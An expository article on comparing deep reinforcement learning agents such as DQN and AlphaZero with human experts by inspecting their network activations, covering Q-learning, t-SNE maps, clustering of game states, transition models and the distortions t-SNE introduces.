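# Comparing deep reinforcement learning agents with human experts by inspecting learned representations

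## Policies, strategies and what can be compared

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to act by trial and error. A program plays a game many thousands of times and adjusts the network so that play that led to more points or wins becomes more likely. In chess and Go, the resulting programs play better than any human, and in several video games they match or beat skilled players. To find out whether these programs also play the way skilled people do, researchers have compared human play with the programs' play, with the numbers their networks compute along the way, or with both.

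The question of how game-playing programs compare with human experts reached a wide public in March 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go professional Lee Sedol by four games to one. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) reports that commentators found AlphaGo's style refreshing and a few of its moves highly surprising, and that human players now study its games for ideas. Even when a program plays the same move an expert would have played, it may have chosen it differently.

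### Reinforcement learning in one game

In Breakout, an Atari game from the 1970s, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. The *state* is the situation at one moment, including where the ball, the paddle and the remaining bricks are and which way the ball is moving. The *actions* are the paddle movements, and the *reward* is the points for each brick the ball removes. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) describes the standard scheme, in which the agent (the program that plays) picks an action at each step, arrives in a new state and receives a reward, aiming to maximize the *return*, the sum of its rewards.

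A *policy* is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. It can specify a single action or assign a probability to every action. A *value* is a forecast of the return. The state value V(s) estimates how many points will follow from state s if the agent follows its policy, and the action value Q(s, a) estimates how many will follow if it first takes action a and then follows its policy. In Breakout, V is a single estimate for the current situation, while Q gives separate estimates for moving left, moving right and staying put.

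Q-learning, one of the basic algorithms, improves the action values after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ the new state, and max Q(s′, a′) the rating of the best action available there. The discount factor γ makes later points count for a little less, and the learning rate α sets the size of the correction. Suppose, with invented figures, that the agent rates "left" at 17, moves left, gains one point, and also rates the best action in the new state at 17. With γ = 0.99, the better estimate is 1 + 0.99 × 17 = 17.83. With α = 0.1, the agent raises its rating for "left" by a tenth of the difference, to 17.083. Millions of such corrections produce a set of ratings, and the policy is to take the action with the highest rating.

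Agents can learn strategies that the training procedure does not specify. After enough training on Breakout, an agent digs a tunnel at the side of the wall and sends the ball through it, so that the ball bounces around behind the bricks and clears many of them without the paddle. In one game, the agent's value estimate rose from about 17 while it was removing the lowest bricks to about 21 when the ball was about to break through, and to above 23 once it had. Tunnelling is a *strategy*, a pattern of play that extends over time, serves a goal and is recognisable in different situations. The network only rates paddle movements, many times a second, and has no output for tunnelling. The policy completely specifies the agent's behaviour, whereas a strategy is a description that somebody gives to a stretch of that behaviour. Two players can therefore share a strategy even if thousands of their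 individual movements differ.

### DQN and AlphaZero

Much of the work on comparing agents with people goes back to two systems. The older is the deep Q-network, or DQN. Breakout has too many possible screens for a table with a row for each, so DQN computes the action values with a neural network that takes the raw pixels as input. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) reported in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* that DQN outperformed all earlier learning methods on six of seven Atari games and surpassed an expert human player on three. The network received only the video, the reward, the signal that a game had ended and the list of possible actions, with no hand-made description of the game. By 2015 its developers had extended the test to 49 games.

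AlphaZero plays board games by combining a neural network with search. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a single network that takes a position and returns a probability for every legal move and an estimate of the game's outcome. Monte Carlo tree search then explores continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly and that the search has not yet visited often, and AlphaZero chooses its move according to how often the search visited each one. The program starts with only the rules and trains entirely on games against itself (self-play). After each game, training moves the outcome estimate v towards the actual result z and the move probabilities **p** towards the search probabilities **π** by reducing the loss (z − v)² − **π**ᵀ log **p**, plus a small penalty on large network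 weights.

This design complicates any comparison with people. AlphaZero wins games by combining the network with the search, so inspecting the network covers only half of the player. When McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, studied how its move choices changed during training, they left out the search, so they could read the changes directly from the network's probabilities. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, used both parts, reasoning that each plays its own role in deciding the move. Plaat likens search to the way human players look ahead in their heads, and Silver and colleagues called AlphaZero's selective search arguably more "human-like" than that of Stockfish, the strongest conventional chess program of 2016. But they were comparing AlphaZero with another machine. AlphaZero examined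 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish 70 million, both far more than any human player can examine.

### Activation vectors, embeddings and maps

A neural network processes a game state in layers, each of which combines the numbers from the previous layer into a new list. The list a layer produces for one game state is called an *activation vector*. Early layers closely reflect the input, such as pixels or piece positions, while later layers hold whatever training has made useful for choosing a move.

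Once training ends, the network's weights no longer change, so anyone with a copy can record its activations at any layer for a million positions without affecting how it plays. Saulières calls explanations produced after the learning phase *post-hoc*, in contrast to *intrinsic* ones, where the policy is readable by design, for example because it consists of a short set of rules. McGrath and colleagues worked post-hoc because AlphaZero already existed and they wanted to understand that system rather than a more readable substitute. If a network has a memory, its activations depend on earlier inputs as well as the current screen, so the researcher has to replay the whole sequence.

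Researchers can feed the network positions that a human player reached, as well as positions from the agent's own games. DQN's developers did this to plot human and agent play in one figure.

People use the word *embedding* for two different things. One is a set of vectors, often with hundreds of numbers each, in which distance is meant to reflect similarity. If two game states have activation vectors close together, the network treats them roughly alike at that layer. The other is a flat picture of those vectors, usually drawn with t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding), a method that places high-dimensional points in two or three dimensions and tries to keep near neighbours near. Using *embedding* only for the vectors and calling the picture a *map* helps avoid confusion. Reducing a few hundred dimensions to two distorts some of the distances between points, so a group that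 an algorithm finds among the vectors is a different kind of evidence from a group that a reader sees on the map. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) present both kinds in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, a study of agents that play Capture the Flag. They grouped short stretches of play using vectors of 128 numbers, and separately drew a t-SNE map of the agent's activations.

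### Four questions that are easy to confuse

"Does the agent play like a human expert?" can mean at least four things:

- **States.** Does the agent get into the same situations as the human player?
- **Actions.** In the same situation, does it do the same thing?
- **Representation.** Does its network tell situations apart in terms that a human player would use?
- **Strategy.** Does its play follow the same pattern over time, for the same purpose?

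An agent can resemble human experts in one respect and differ greatly in another, as Capture the Flag shows. In this game, two teams in a maze try to carry off each other's flag, and tagging an opponent sends them back to base. The agents that Jaderberg and colleagues trained learned, among other things, to wait in the opponents' base for a missing flag to reappear, a tactic that human players know well and call base camping.

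Agents and people resemble each other in the states they reach. For example, both sometimes stand in the enemy base with no flag in sight. Their actions differ once an opponent appears. On average, the agents attempted a tag 258 milliseconds after an opponent came into view, while the human players took 559 milliseconds. The agents hit with 80% of their attempts, compared with 48% for the humans. The humans had the advantage at long range, with 17% of their tags coming from more than five map units away, compared with only 0.5% of the agents' tags. The controls also differed, since the agent had a fixed menu of 540 combined actions and coarser steering than a person has.

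Simple linear classifiers could detect from the agent's activations whether it was holding the flag or would soon be in the opponents' base. The network therefore encodes distinctions that a player would recognise, but nobody recorded comparable data from the players, so the two sets of representations cannot be compared directly. Strategies can be compared, though the result depends on how much of the play is considered. Both the agent and humans used base camping. However, when Jaderberg and colleagues compared how often each kind of behaviour occurred, human play was closest to the agent as it had been after 200,000 training games. Training continued to about 450,000 games, and the finished agent's mix of behaviours was further from the human one.

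Chess is a simpler case. Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero, which had never seen a human game, independently discovered the twelve most popular human openings and played them often during training. In these openings, it reached the same states by the same actions as human players. Its behaviour had converged with theirs, but this does not show why it chose those moves. Schut and colleagues define a *plan* as a deliberate sequence of actions, where "deliberate" means that there is an underlying reason for it. Most people who ask about strategy want to know that reason, which cannot be seen in the moves themselves.

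### What a human player leaves behind

A researcher can read every number in the agent's network, for any position, as often as needed, but a human player usually leaves only a list of moves and perhaps the time spent on each. Schut and colleagues picture what humans represent and what the machine represents as two overlapping regions, with shared knowledge in the overlap. This picture is helpful, but researchers can directly measure only the machine's region.

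Researchers often use the agent's own network to represent the human side of the comparison. To look for knowledge peculiar to AlphaZero, Schut and colleagues compared the network's activation vectors for positions from AlphaZero's games with its vectors for positions from human games. The "human" vectors are AlphaZero's encoding of positions that people reached, and they contain no information about what those people were thinking. Such a comparison can show that human games produce activations in different regions of the network's activation space, but not that people and AlphaZero encode chess differently, because it does not measure how people encode chess.

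Researchers can gather more evidence from human experts. McGrath and colleagues asked Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion, for a qualitative assessment of AlphaZero's opening play, and other researchers have recorded players' eye movements or brain activity. An expert's commentary is valuable, but it gives the expert's stated reasons for a move and does not record how they chose it. Being able to read an agent's activations does not settle the comparison either. McGrath and colleagues caution that the fit between a network's representation and a person's mental model of the same concept remains an open problem.

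### Who counts as an expert

"Human expert" has meant quite different people in different studies.

| Work | Game | Human standard | Part the humans played |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mnih and colleagues | Seven Atari games | An expert human player | Set a score to beat |
| DQN, 2015 version | 49 Atari games | A professional games tester | Set the 100% mark |
| Jaderberg and colleagues | Capture the Flag | 40 people with experience of first-person games, the best fifth labelled "strong"; separately, two professional games testers | Played with and against agents |
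| Silver and colleagues | Chess, shogi, Go | None: the opponents were other programs | None in the matches |
| McGrath and colleagues | Chess | Records of top-level play; Kramnik | Supplied moves for comparison; assessed the openings |
| Schut and colleagues | Chess | Four top grandmasters | Solved positions before and after seeing AlphaZero's moves |

The best fifth of forty volunteers is eight people, who may be good at their game without being nearly as skilled at it as a grandmaster is at chess. Using a single games tester raises a different concern, because one person's habits are treated as representative of human play in general. This matters a good deal for claims about style, but little when the tester only supplies a score.

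Most of the early claims of human-level play were in fact about scores. For the Atari games, Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* gives the formula:

100 × (DQN score − random score) / (human score − random score)

The human-normalized score sets random play at 0% and the professional tester at 100%. If random play earns 100 points and the tester 1,100, an agent with 850 points scores 75%. The formula uses only total points, so in Breakout it would rate a player who patiently returns every ball and a player who digs a tunnel as equal if they finished with the same total. A total also combines the effects of strategy, reflexes and aim. When Jaderberg and colleagues lowered their agents' tagging accuracy to about the human level, the agents won less often but still more often than the humans did, so good aim explained only part of their advantage.

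There is also direct evidence that an agent can score highly by relying on something other than what a person has learned, and that its score on the original game alone would not reveal this. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) built variations of Atari games, including some simpler than the versions the agents had trained on. The agents' performance dropped sharply on these easier games, across several algorithms and network designs, while human players showed no such drop. Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents had been relying on shortcuts, regularities of the original game that happened to earn points there.

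## Maps of human and agent play in one picture

In 2015, DQN's developers used a t-SNE map to compare the game states that the agent and a person reached. Each dot on such a map is one state. When the dots are coloured by player, a reader can see whether the human's and the agent's states mix or stay apart.

### How t-SNE places the dots

Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton published t-SNE in 2008. The method takes n vectors x₁, …, xₙ, here the activation vectors of n game states, and returns n points y₁, …, yₙ in the plane. The axes have no meaning, and only which points are near each other matters.

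The algorithm begins in the original space, where it converts distances into probabilities. For every pair of states i and j it computes

p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

Here ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ is the straight-line distance between the two vectors, and σᵢ is the width of a bell curve centred on state i. The sum runs over every state k except i, so the probabilities for state i add up to 1. p(j|i) can be read as the chance of picking state j as a neighbour of i, with closer states more likely to be picked. If there are only three other states, at distances 1, 2 and 3 from state i, their probabilities are 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01 when σᵢ = 1, and 0.49, 0.33 and 0.18 when σᵢ = 2.

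The width therefore decides how many neighbours count. The user sets it indirectly, by choosing a *perplexity*:

Perp(i) = 2^H(i), where H(i) = −Σⱼ p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i)

H(i) is the entropy, which measures in bits how evenly the probability spreads over the neighbours. Perplexity turns this into an effective number of neighbours, which comes to 1.7 in the example with the narrow curve and 2.8 with the wide one. The user picks one perplexity for the whole map, typically between 5 and 50, and the algorithm finds the σᵢ that gives each state that value. A state in a crowded region, such as an opening screen that recurs in every game, gets a narrow curve, and an isolated state gets a wide one. The algorithm then combines the two directions,

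pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n

which leaves one number for each pair and makes the numbers for the whole collection add up to 1.

In the plane, t-SNE measures closeness with a different curve:

qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σₖ≠ₗ (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹

The sum runs over all pairs of different points k and l. This curve is Student's t-distribution with one degree of freedom, which gives the method the "t" in its name. It has heavy tails, meaning that it falls off slowly. At distance 3, a bell curve of width 1 has dropped to 0.011 of its peak, while 1/(1 + 3²) is still 0.1. Ignoring the normalising sums, two points 3 units apart in the original space must therefore be more than 9 units apart in the plane to have the same closeness. Near neighbours hardly move, since a distance of 1 in the original space corresponds to about 0.8 in the plane. A point in several hundred dimensions can have far more neighbours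 at roughly the same distance than will fit around a point in the plane. Using a bell curve in the plane as well would crowd these neighbours into the middle of the map, and the heavy tails prevent this by letting them spread out.

The algorithm scatters the points at random and then moves them until the q values match the p values as well as it can manage. It measures the mismatch by the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

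C = KL(P‖Q) = Σᵢ≠ⱼ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

where P and Q are the two complete sets of probabilities. C is zero only if they are identical. To reduce C, the algorithm repeatedly moves each point a small step against the gradient

∂C/∂yᵢ = 4 Σⱼ (pᵢⱼ − qᵢⱼ)(yᵢ − yⱼ) / (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)

The step acts like a set of springs between the points. It pulls two points together if pᵢⱼ is larger than qᵢⱼ, which means they are too far apart, and pushes them apart if pᵢⱼ is smaller.

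The divergence penalises separating similar points far more than placing dissimilar points together. If a pair has p = 0.010 and q = 0.001, the map has separated two near neighbours, which adds 0.010 × log 10, or about 0.023, to the sum. When those values are swapped, the map has placed two dissimilar points close together, and the pair's term is about −0.002. This error increases the divergence only because the q values must add up to 1, so a higher q for this pair leaves less for the others. The algorithm therefore prioritises keeping near neighbours together over preserving other distances, so the distance between two separate groups on a map is not a reliable measure of how different they are.

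t-SNE arranges the dots without any information about who produced each state. Researchers colour them by player afterwards, so the player labels cannot affect the layout. The method also arranges one fixed set of points and provides no rule for placing new ones. Researchers therefore have to include human and agent states in the same run, because positions on separate maps cannot be compared.

### Space Invaders, played by a person and by DQN

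DQN's developers passed Space Invaders states from 30 minutes of human play and 2 hours of the agent's play through the trained network. For each state, they recorded the activation vector of the last hidden layer, just before the action values. They then ran t-SNE on all the vectors together and coloured the human states orange and the agent's states blue. The two colours formed similar structures, with overlapping clusters. The developers also showed screenshots from both players next to selected points.

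The first of their two conclusions is that the network's representation generalises to states produced by a policy other than its own. DQN had learned from its own games, and a person might reach situations that those games seldom contained. The network could have encoded such situations haphazardly, or lumped them together, apart from the agent's states. Since the human states showed much the same structure as the agent's, the network apparently distinguished between them in the same ways. This conclusion would hold even if the person had played badly, or quite unlike DQN, as long as the network still encoded the states in an orderly way.

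The developers also inferred from the overlapping clusters that the agent follows sequences of states similar to those in human play. This conclusion about behaviour depends on the agent and the human having reached similar situations. It also goes beyond the picture, because the dots don't show the order in which the states were visited. Two players could visit the same situations in a different order and still produce overlapping clusters.

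The level of human skill in this comparison is also unclear. In the caption, the developers describe the play only as human and do not say whether it came from the professional games tester whose scores set the 100% mark.

Because the map is built from DQN's own encoding of the human states, it may not show differences between the players that this encoding leaves out. A researcher can avoid this by building the map from the game itself. *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) does this for the submarine game Seaquest, using the contents of the console's memory, which record the state of the game without any agent's interpretation. Agents trained with A2C, which adjusts a policy with the help of value estimates, and agents trained by an evolutionary method occupied similar parts of the shared map and had settled on the same mediocre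 way of playing. Agents trained with Ape-X, a large-scale relative of DQN, occupied a distinct part. All these players were programs, but human games could be placed on such a map just as easily. The drawback is that memory contents give no special weight to what matters in play, so two states can differ in many bytes even when the best move is the same.

### Putting names to groups of dots

Steven Moore and John Stamper compared agents with people in *Exploring Expertise through Visualizing Agent Policies and Human Strategies in Open-Ended Games*. dblp's *12th EDM 2019* lists it as a paper from a workshop on games and educational data mining in Montréal in July 2019, and Krishnan and Martens (2022), in *Towards the Automatic Synthesis of Interpretable Chess Tactics*, cite it as an application of t-SNE to the behaviour of game-playing agents. Comparing agent policies with human strategies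 requires more than the Space Invaders map could provide, because t-SNE positions the dots without describing them, and a person has to look at a group of dots and work out what the player is doing there.

Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, showed that a person can learn a lot about how DQN plays from such groups. They let trained networks play Breakout, Seaquest and Pac-Man and recorded 120,000 states, each with the 512 activations of the last hidden layer. Because t-SNE is slow on so much data, they first reduced the activations to 50 dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the vectors vary most. They then ran a faster approximation of t-SNE.

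Zahavy and colleagues wrote programs for each game that extracted features from the screen, such as the position of the ball, the number of missing bricks or the level of oxygen. They then coloured the dots on their maps by one feature at a time. Clicking on a dot showed the screen it stood for and a saliency map, which highlights the pixels where a slight change would most alter the network's value estimate. The researchers found the hand-made features very powerful and named the manual work as their drawback. Another drawback is that people can easily miss a distinction nobody thinks to colour.

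In Breakout, the researchers could follow the tunnelling strategy across the map. Three clusters contained states in which the agent was digging at the left side of the wall, and they differed in the ball's position and direction. Once play entered these clusters, it stayed there until the tunnel was open. It then always passed through a single narrow point on the map to reach the clusters for the later phase, in which the agent tries to keep the ball above the bricks. The researchers therefore treated tunnelling as an *option*, the reinforcement learning term for a stretch of behaviour with its own conditions for starting and stopping.

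Another Breakout cluster came from a bug in the emulator, the software that imitates the old console. The bug sometimes lets the ball slip through an almost finished tunnel. These states look on screen like states with a closed wall, but they formed their own cluster, and the network gave them values as high as those of the other tunnel states. Zahavy and colleagues took this as a sign that the representation reflects the game's dynamics as well as its pixels. The map also showed that the agent often got stuck when only a few bricks were left. The ball bounced along a fixed path without hitting anything, and the agent kept returning to the same states.

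Seaquest is more useful for comparing DQN with people, because DQN was bad at it. DQN scored about 5,000 points, while Zahavy and colleagues give roughly 100,000 for human experts. The player steers a submarine, shoots enemies and picks up divers before the oxygen runs out. A player who surfaces with six divers gets a large bonus, one who surfaces with fewer only refills the oxygen, and one who surfaces with none loses a life.

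The states on the map divided mainly by oxygen level and by whether a diver was on board, both distinctions a human player would recognise. But the network's value estimates did not rise when a diver was available or on board, and the agent never collected more than two divers. Saliency maps of individual states also suggested that the network had not learned the value of divers. In one state, the network responded to a diver and the agent shot at it as though it were an enemy, and in another the network did not respond to the diver at all.

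The agent had learned to shoot as many enemies as possible, to surface for air if it happened to have a diver, and otherwise to stay just below the surface and keep shooting. Zahavy and colleagues blame the reward, because shooting earns it immediately, while rescuing divers earns it only after the sixth. DQN's training also clips every reward to the range from −1 to 1, which shrinks the bonus for a full load. So a network can separate states by a feature that is central to the experts' strategy even if the agent doesn't follow that strategy. Colouring the map only by "diver on board" would give too favourable an impression of the agent.

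The Pac-Man map showed that the agent's policy was tied to particular places. The agent collected the four bonus items in the corners in a regular order, starting at the bottom left and crossing to the top right. In one cluster of states, it hid in the top-left corner to avoid the ghosts. States in which a bonus box worth 100 points was visible had relatively low values, again because the rewards were clipped. A person who can read the score would be unlikely to value the box so low.

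### From a map to a model of transitions

Arrows and colours help a reader follow the play, but the reader must still interpret much of the map by eye. Zahavy and colleagues therefore also turned the dots into a small model with about twenty states, which they call a *semi-aggregated Markov decision process*. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a game by its individual states, single actions and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, which for an Atari game is far too much to read. The semi-aggregated version groups the states into clusters and treats everything the agent does between entering one cluster and reaching another as one *skill*.

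A toy example in their paper shows why the grouping has to start from a suitable representation. An agent walks through a maze to a ball and then back to the start. Both trips cross the same squares, so clusters based on location mix them. The researchers gave each square the coordinates (x, y) before the agent reached the ball and (2L − x, y) afterwards, where L is the width of the maze. This places the return trip in a mirror image of the maze, and the clusters then match "go to the ball" and "go home". The Atari games have no such hand-made coordinates, so DQN's activations must already separate the phases of play.

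For Atari, each state enters the clustering with three numbers, its two coordinates on the t-SNE map and the network's value estimate, all rescaled to the same spread. The clustering is a variant of k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of K cluster centres and then recomputes the centres. Zahavy and colleagues changed the assignment so that it takes the surrounding play into account:

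c(xₜ) = the cluster i with the smallest Σₛ ‖xₛ − μᵢ‖², for s from t − w to t + w

Here xₜ is the state at time t, μᵢ is the centre of cluster i, and w is the number of steps the algorithm uses on either side of t. If a state moves towards another cluster for only a moment, the algorithm still groups it with the states just before and after it.

The rest of the model is estimated mostly by counting. Suppose the agent leaves cluster 2 a hundred times, arriving in cluster 3 seventy times and in cluster 5 thirty times. The model then contains two skills that start in cluster 2, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. A skill's length is the average number of steps between entering the first cluster and reaching the second, and its reward is the discounted sum of points earned on the way. The researchers ignored skills shorter than two steps and transitions with a probability under 0.1.

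They built such models with 15 to 25 clusters and windows of different sizes and chose among them by four criteria. One was the value error, ‖v − v′‖ / ‖v‖, where v stands for the clusters' values, estimated by averaging DQN's value estimates, and v′ for those implied by the model's transitions and rewards. The others favoured compact clusters, long stays within a cluster and predictable exits. None of 10,000 models built on random clusters scored better than the chosen one, but random clusters are easy to beat because they ignore both the map and the order of play. The model's values also came close to DQN's own, and the automatic clusters for Breakout largely agreed with those the researchers had drawn by hand, which is stronger evidence for the model. In most clusters, the agent also tended to score more points in games where it more often took the model's top-rated skill.

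The clusters are based on map coordinates, so any distortion from t-SNE affects them too. Zahavy and colleagues also tried clustering the activations without t-SNE, but kept the map because it was fast and gave nice results.

The transition probabilities give the order of play that the Space Invaders map lacked. A researcher could put human and DQN states through one run of t-SNE, cluster them together and estimate separate transition probabilities for each player. If the person and the agent moved between the clusters in the same order and with similar frequencies, that would directly support the claim about similar sequences. However, Zahavy and colleagues modelled only DQN's games, and few people have worked on maps of this kind since. Visual analysis is the least studied way of explaining a policy in Saulières's survey, with ten works. Only three of them examine a network's internal representation,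 and all three study DQNs that play Atari games.

### Imitation and reward in MimicBot

Whether an agent learned by imitation or from rewards may also affect how its network groups states. In *MimicBot*, Pezzotti (2021) makes a small comparison, though without human experts, using a computer version of Blood Bowl, a board game modelled on American football. He first trained a network to copy a scripted bot that plays about as well as a human novice, using 400,000 state-action pairs from 200 games. Starting from that network, he trained MimicBot with a mixture of imitation and rewards, then improved it further through self-play. Five of his bots each played twenty games against the scripted one, and he drew a separate t-SNE map for each bot.

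The imitator's map grouped states by the type of action that followed, such as blocking an opponent or moving a piece. On MimicBot's map the types of action were spread out, and the states were arranged by value, from hopeless positions to those just before a touchdown. Pezzotti concludes that the imitator remembers which action goes with which state and cannot tell good positions from bad ones. The second claim goes too far, because imitation never trained the part of the network that estimates values, so the colours on the imitator's map could hardly have shown an order by value. The difference in grouping is still a useful warning for comparisons with people, since one network may place two states together because the same action follows them, while another does so because they are likely to lead to the same result.

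The bot's actions gave clearer evidence of a new strategy. After self-play, it used long passes, which it cannot have copied from the scripted bot because the scripted bot had never played them. Pezzotti could establish this from each bot's choice of actions, and the map only showed where in the game those actions occurred.

Another bot started from the imitator and then trained on rewards alone. Its map was better organised than the imitator's and resembled MimicBot's. But its value estimates had collapsed to zero, and the bot trained this way could neither score nor win.

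## What overlap on a map does and does not show

DQN's developers inferred from overlapping clusters that their agent follows sequences of states similar to those in human play. That inference can fail at several steps between playing the game and drawing the map. Researchers can check most of these steps with existing recordings, and some of the checks don't require a map.

### The order of states

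Two players' dots can overlap completely on the map even if the players share no transitions. Suppose a game has three situations, A, B and C. One player repeats the order A-B-C and the other repeats A-C-B, and each spends a third of the time in each situation. Their dots land in the same places and in the same proportions, but the first player only moves from A to B, B to C and C to A, while the second only moves from A to C, C to B and B to A.

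DQN's input helps a little because the network receives the last four frames together. Each state therefore contains a fraction of a second of history, enough to show which way a missile is flying. But a strategy can easily take ten seconds, and the state does not show what the player was doing that long ago.

Counting transitions separately for each player exposes the difference. Let P_h(j|i) and P_a(j|i) be the probabilities that the human and the agent go from situation i to situation j. The distance

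D(i) = ½ Σⱼ |P_h(j|i) − P_a(j|i)|

is 0 if both players leave i in the same way and 1 if they never leave it for the same place. In the example it is 1 for all three situations. If the human went from A to B 70% of the time and to C 30% of the time, and the agent split its moves evenly, D(A) would be 0.2.

Two players can make the same single transitions equally often but visit clusters in a different order. A player who repeats A-B-A-C and one who repeats A-B-A-B-A-C-A-C have identical transition tables, because both go from A to B half the time and to C the other half, and both always return directly to A. But the first alternates between B and C, while the second visits each twice before switching. Comparing longer sequences reveals this difference but requires more data. With 20 clusters, there are 380 possible moves from one cluster to another and 7,220 possible sequences of two moves,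 and half an hour of human play will contain few examples of most of these sequences.

### Human states in the agent's encoding

The Space Invaders map shows the human's states in DQN's encoding, which was trained only to predict points. If each action has the same expected points in one situation as in another, training doesn't push the network to encode the two differently, however different they look to an expert.

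Suppose a Seaquest expert has five divers on board and is looking for the sixth. If DQN's network gave this screen nearly the same activations as the same screen with one diver, the expert's carefully prepared moment would appear at nearly the same point on the map as an ordinary moment from the agent's game. This could happen, but it is not certain, since DQN did separate states with a diver from states without one.

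If a network gives two different states the same activations at the inspected layer, no method that starts from those activations can tell the states apart, whether it is a map, a clustering or a statistical test. A network without memory always gives the same input the same activations, so if the human's activations differ from the agent's, the two players reached different states. Matching activations are less conclusive, because the players may have reached either the same states or different states that the network does not distinguish at that layer.

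States can also overlap because they look alike. Zhang, Lieffers and Pvarelal (2024), in *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, object that the earlier t-SNE studies used Atari games with fixed scenes, where it is hard to tell whether a network groups states by meaning or by pixels. They used Procgen, a set of games in which a program generates new levels, so two states can play the same role in the game without looking alike.

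The remedy is to repeat the comparison with several encodings. One can consist of features that experts name, such as the number of divers and the oxygen level, and another can come from the same network before training. *An Atari Model Zoo* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) includes untrained networks along with the trained ones to show how training changes the weights, and these could also be used here. If human and agent states overlap just as much in an untrained network, the overlap does not come from what the agent has learned. A probe can show whether the activations preserve a particular distinction, but not whether the agent acts on it.

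### States that every player reaches

Every game of Space Invaders begins with the same rows of invaders, so the early screens look much alike whoever is playing. If this phase lasts 30 seconds, it takes up half of a one-minute game but only a tenth of a five-minute game. Two poor players, whose games are short, can therefore overlap more than two good ones, even if they have no strategy in common. Players can also overlap later in a game when the position leaves them little choice, as in chess, where nearly everyone recaptures a queen.

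DQN's action values can identify some of the uninformative states. In a Pong example that DQN's developers published, all actions had values around 0.7 while the ball was on its way to the agent's paddle. A moment later "up" still had a high value, but "down" had fallen to −0.9 because moving down would have meant missing the ball. One could drop states like the first from the comparison, since it hardly matters what the player does there. But actions can also have equal values when the choice between them would reveal a player's habits. In Breakout, for example, digging a tunnel on the left of the wall may earn as many points as digging on the right.

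The comparison is safer with control players, such as a program that presses buttons at random, a beginner, or an agent trained by another method. If the expert's states overlap with the random player's as much as with DQN's, the overlap reflects the game and is not evidence about DQN. Comparing stretches of play from the same stage of a game also keeps differences in survival time from affecting the result.

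### Distortions from t-SNE

Even if the activations capture everything that matters, the map may not show it. In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) ran t-SNE on two artificial groups of points, one ten times as spread out as the other, and both looked about the same size on the map. t-SNE does this by design, because it adapts the width σᵢ to the local density. So an agent whose states cover a larger area of the map than a person's has not necessarily played with more variety.

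Gaps between groups on the map were just as unreliable. With three groups of 50 points, one pair five times as far apart as another, a map made at a perplexity of 50 showed the arrangement well. With 200 points in each group, none of the perplexities tested did. A map of 500 points of pure noise in 100 dimensions showed convincing clumps at a perplexity of 2.

The layout also depends on where the dots start. In *Initialization is critical for preserving global data structure in both t-SNE and UMAP*, Kobak and Linderman (2021) ran t-SNE on 7,000 points from a slightly noisy circle. It produced a knot from random starting positions and a circle from positions set by principal component analysis (PCA). They then tested both starts on three single-cell datasets, each with hundreds of thousands of cells. The correlation between the original distances and those on the map was 0.18 to 0.36 with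 random starts and 0.28 to 0.66 with PCA. PCA improved reproducibility much more. Positions on maps of random subsamples correlated with those on the map of all the data at 0.06 to 0.33 with random starts and at 0.92 to 0.98 with PCA. Switching to UMAP, a newer method of the same family, does not help by itself, since UMAP did about as badly from a random start.

Maps of game-playing agents' states show the same instability. Zhang and colleagues mapped nearly 25,000 states from the platform game CoinRun, and the layout changed drastically when they left out half of the states or used a new random seed. Their solution is to train a small network along with the agent that assigns every state a fixed position in the plane and can also place new states. However, this method adds terms to the training objective and feeds the cluster labels back into the policy, so it cannot be used to inspect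 an agent that has already been trained.

More recent work has moved from examples to proofs. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, showed that clearly separated groups and groups that are barely separated can produce exactly the same map. The reason lies in the formula for p(j|i). If we add the same constant C to every squared distance, each term in the formula becomes

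exp(−(d² + C) / 2σ²) = exp(−C / 2σ²) · exp(−d² / 2σ²)

Adding a constant C to every squared distance between states leaves the t-SNE map unchanged, because the factor exp(−C / 2σ²) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator of the probabilities, so it cancels. Suppose there are two groups of states, with states in the same group 1 apart and states in different groups 3 apart. The squared distances are 1 and 9. Adding 99 makes them 100 and 108, so the distances become 10 and about 10.4. States in different groups are now only 4% farther apart than states in the same group, instead of three times as far, but t-SNE still draws the same two islands. Separate islands of human and agent dots may therefore reflect a very slight difference in the activations.

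The opposite error, drawing distant points close together, matters more for claims of similarity. Bergam and colleagues proved that no finished t-SNE map can show one point as extremely far from all the rest, however far away it was in the data. In practice, t-SNE often drew outliers among the other points. They mapped 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent and far from the rest. t-SNE mixed the fraudulent records in with the ordinary ones, while PCA kept most of them apart. If an expert occasionally reaches a situation that the agent has never seen, t-SNE may likewise put those few points in the middle of the agent's cluster, and a reader would see overlap where the two players differ most.

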